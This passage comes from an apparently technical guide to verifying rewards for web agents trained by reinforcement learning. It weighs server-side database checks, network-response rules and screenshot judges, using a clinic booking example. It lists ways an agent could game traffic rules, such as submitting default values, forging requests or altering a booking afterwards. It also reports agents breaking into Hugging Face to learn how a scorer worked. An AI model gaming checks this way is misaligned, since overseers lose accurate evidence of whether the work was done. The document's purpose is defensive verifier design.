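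To prevent this, the recorder should keep running after the agent stops, and the verifier should check the stored record a little later. *WEBSERV* (2025), a training environment for web agents, uses network activity to decide when a page is ready for the agent's next observation, because a fixed wait can leave the agent with an outdated page. A recorder could use the same method to wait for the reply to the submission request. If the agent causes the evidence to be missing, for example by closing the tab too early, the developer can reasonably give the run a reward of 0.

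The developer should also track the share of undecided runs for each site. A sudden rise could mean that the site has changed its replies or that the agent has found a way to avoid a verdict.

### How an agent could pass without doing the task

Every traffic rule checks for signs that usually accompany success, and an agent could learn to produce those signs without completing the task. If the rule checks only the request's address, the agent can submit the form with its default values. If it checks the payload but not the reply, the agent can send a correct-looking request that the server will refuse. If it accepts any matching request, the agent can make the right booking and later change it. An agent that can run scripts on the page has more options, because it can send requests without using the form.

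Training doesn't make all of these shortcuts equally likely. The agent has to produce a shortcut by chance before a reward can reinforce it, and a shortcut offers little advantage if doing the task properly is just as easy. For a weak agent, submitting a form with default values is therefore a more urgent problem than forging a request, but a capable agent with access to scripts could find both. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked.

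The training record may not reveal that an agent has found a shortcut. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that rising rewards can hide a growing share of exploits, and that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, a developer cannot detect the exploits from the agent's outputs, the verifier's verdicts or even the model's internal values. In the clinic example, the record shows a 1 both for a run that earned its reward legitimately and for one that exploited a flaw in the rule. The developer needs evidence from outside the rule to tell them apart.

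### Why the final check belongs on the server side

The agent chooses what the browser sends and may be able to alter the page or the browser's storage, but it normally has no direct access to the clinic's database. To make a correct appointment appear there, it generally has to get the site to accept a correct booking, which is the task itself. A database check therefore rules out many shortcuts that someone writing a traffic rule would have to anticipate one by one.

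This protection fails if the agent can reach the score, the reset token or the records. The rule must also be right, because if it ignores the branch, an agent can exploit that gap as easily in a database check as in a network check.

If checking stored records after every run is too slow, the developer can check some of them. Egashira and colleagues tried something similar by replacing their flawed verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. When training would otherwise have levelled off, using the correct verifier once every 10 steps was enough to restore most of the lost performance. When training would have collapsed, they had to use it every 2 steps. Even then, the models usually kept producing the pattern that the flawed verifier rewarded alongside correct answers, so occasional checks may not remove unwanted behaviour.

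Random checks of rewarded runs also let the developer estimate how many rewards are wrong. If a check of 300 rewarded runs finds no failures, the true share of wrong rewards is probably below 1%. The developer should repeat the check during training because the agent's behaviour changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training.

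### Feedback for the agent and rewards for training

Network evidence can also help the agent while it works. Yang and colleagues' system keeps this kind of feedback separate from the reward. After each action, the agent receives a short text description of what changed on the page, for example that a new tab opened or that the typed text doesn't match the field's contents. These descriptions come from changes in the DOM, not from network traffic. The reward comes only at the end of the run, when a language model judges whether the agent completed the task.

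Removing the messages lowered success from 70.1% to 64.9% on WebVoyager, from 65.0% to 57.0% on Online-Mind2Web, and from 63.3% to 56.7% on DeepShop, a suite of shopping tasks. Telling the agent whether an action worked therefore seems to help it. But the judge also reads these messages, so removing them may also have affected the quality of the reward.

On the clinic's site, the software could send the agent a message that the server returned a 422 because the phone number was missing. The agent could then correct the form even if the page didn't display the error. Revealing whether the reward rule had passed would be risky, because the agent could keep trying different actions until the rule passed. An agent trained with messages about server replies may depend on them, so the developer should provide the same messages when people use the agent.

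### State changes and visual evidence

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods for agents that operate graphical interfaces, argues for rewards based on verifiable changes. It notes that software often provides fairly objective evidence of what happened, such as a new web address, a changed form or a database entry. A developer can inspect this evidence and reproduce the verdict, which is harder when a language model judges the outcome.

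In the same survey, Hu and colleagues also favour "visual-first" observations, arguing that screenshots, highlighted regions and verifiable state changes often show more clearly than HTML traces alone which actions mattered. This is consistent with their case for verifiable rewards, because they compare these observations with text extracted from a page's HTML, not with server responses. An agent can use screenshots to find the "Book" button while the verifier uses the database to decide whether the booking exists.

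Hu and colleagues also warn that a form submission event cannot fully capture what a user wants from a purchase or a scheduling task. They recommend combining executable checks, feedback from the environment and a model's judgment. For the clinic, a program can check the date and the stored record, while a model can judge a vaguer request such as "choose a doctor who seems good with children". The developer should keep the two parts separate so that the model's approval of the doctor cannot make up for a missing appointment.

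They also propose that software platforms offer a standard way for training systems to get evidence of completed tasks and side effects. Developers would no longer have to work out each site's addresses and status codes, but the approach would depend on site owners providing accurate evidence.

### No direct comparison so far

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained web agents on server response codes and compared the results with training on screenshot rewards. Yang and colleagues' overview of earlier training systems lists rewards from rules, trained judges or prompted judges, and none of its entries mentions network responses.

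Cao and colleagues report the closest result. Their agents completed almost the same number of real-app tasks whether they were trained with rewards from server programs or from a visual judge. However, the programs read the test site's internal state instead of network responses, and this single comparison is too small to rule out a modest benefit from using them.

*Weblica* (2026) uses network traffic for a different purpose, recording it from real websites and replaying it so that agents can train offline. A reward based on status codes could fail badly there. If the agent clicks "Book" and receives a recorded 201, that code is the response to a booking made during the recording, and no server has checked the agent's own payload.

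Cost is another reason to run the comparison. Yang and colleagues paid about $545 for 43,200 GPT-4.1 verdicts in a typical training run, or about 1.3 cents each, while a program can check a recorded response at almost no cost. They reduced their costs by training a smaller judge. The agent trained with that judge had an average success rate of 68.3%, compared with 68.4% with GPT-4.1.

A fair experiment would train copies of the same agent on the same forms, with rewards based on screenshots for one group, network responses for another and the database for a third. The researchers would score all the trained agents using the database and repeat the training several times to allow for chance. Some forms would need to display false confirmations, and some to return misleading success codes. Without such cases, the three rewards would agree on most runs, and the experiment would reveal little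 about which is safest to train on.
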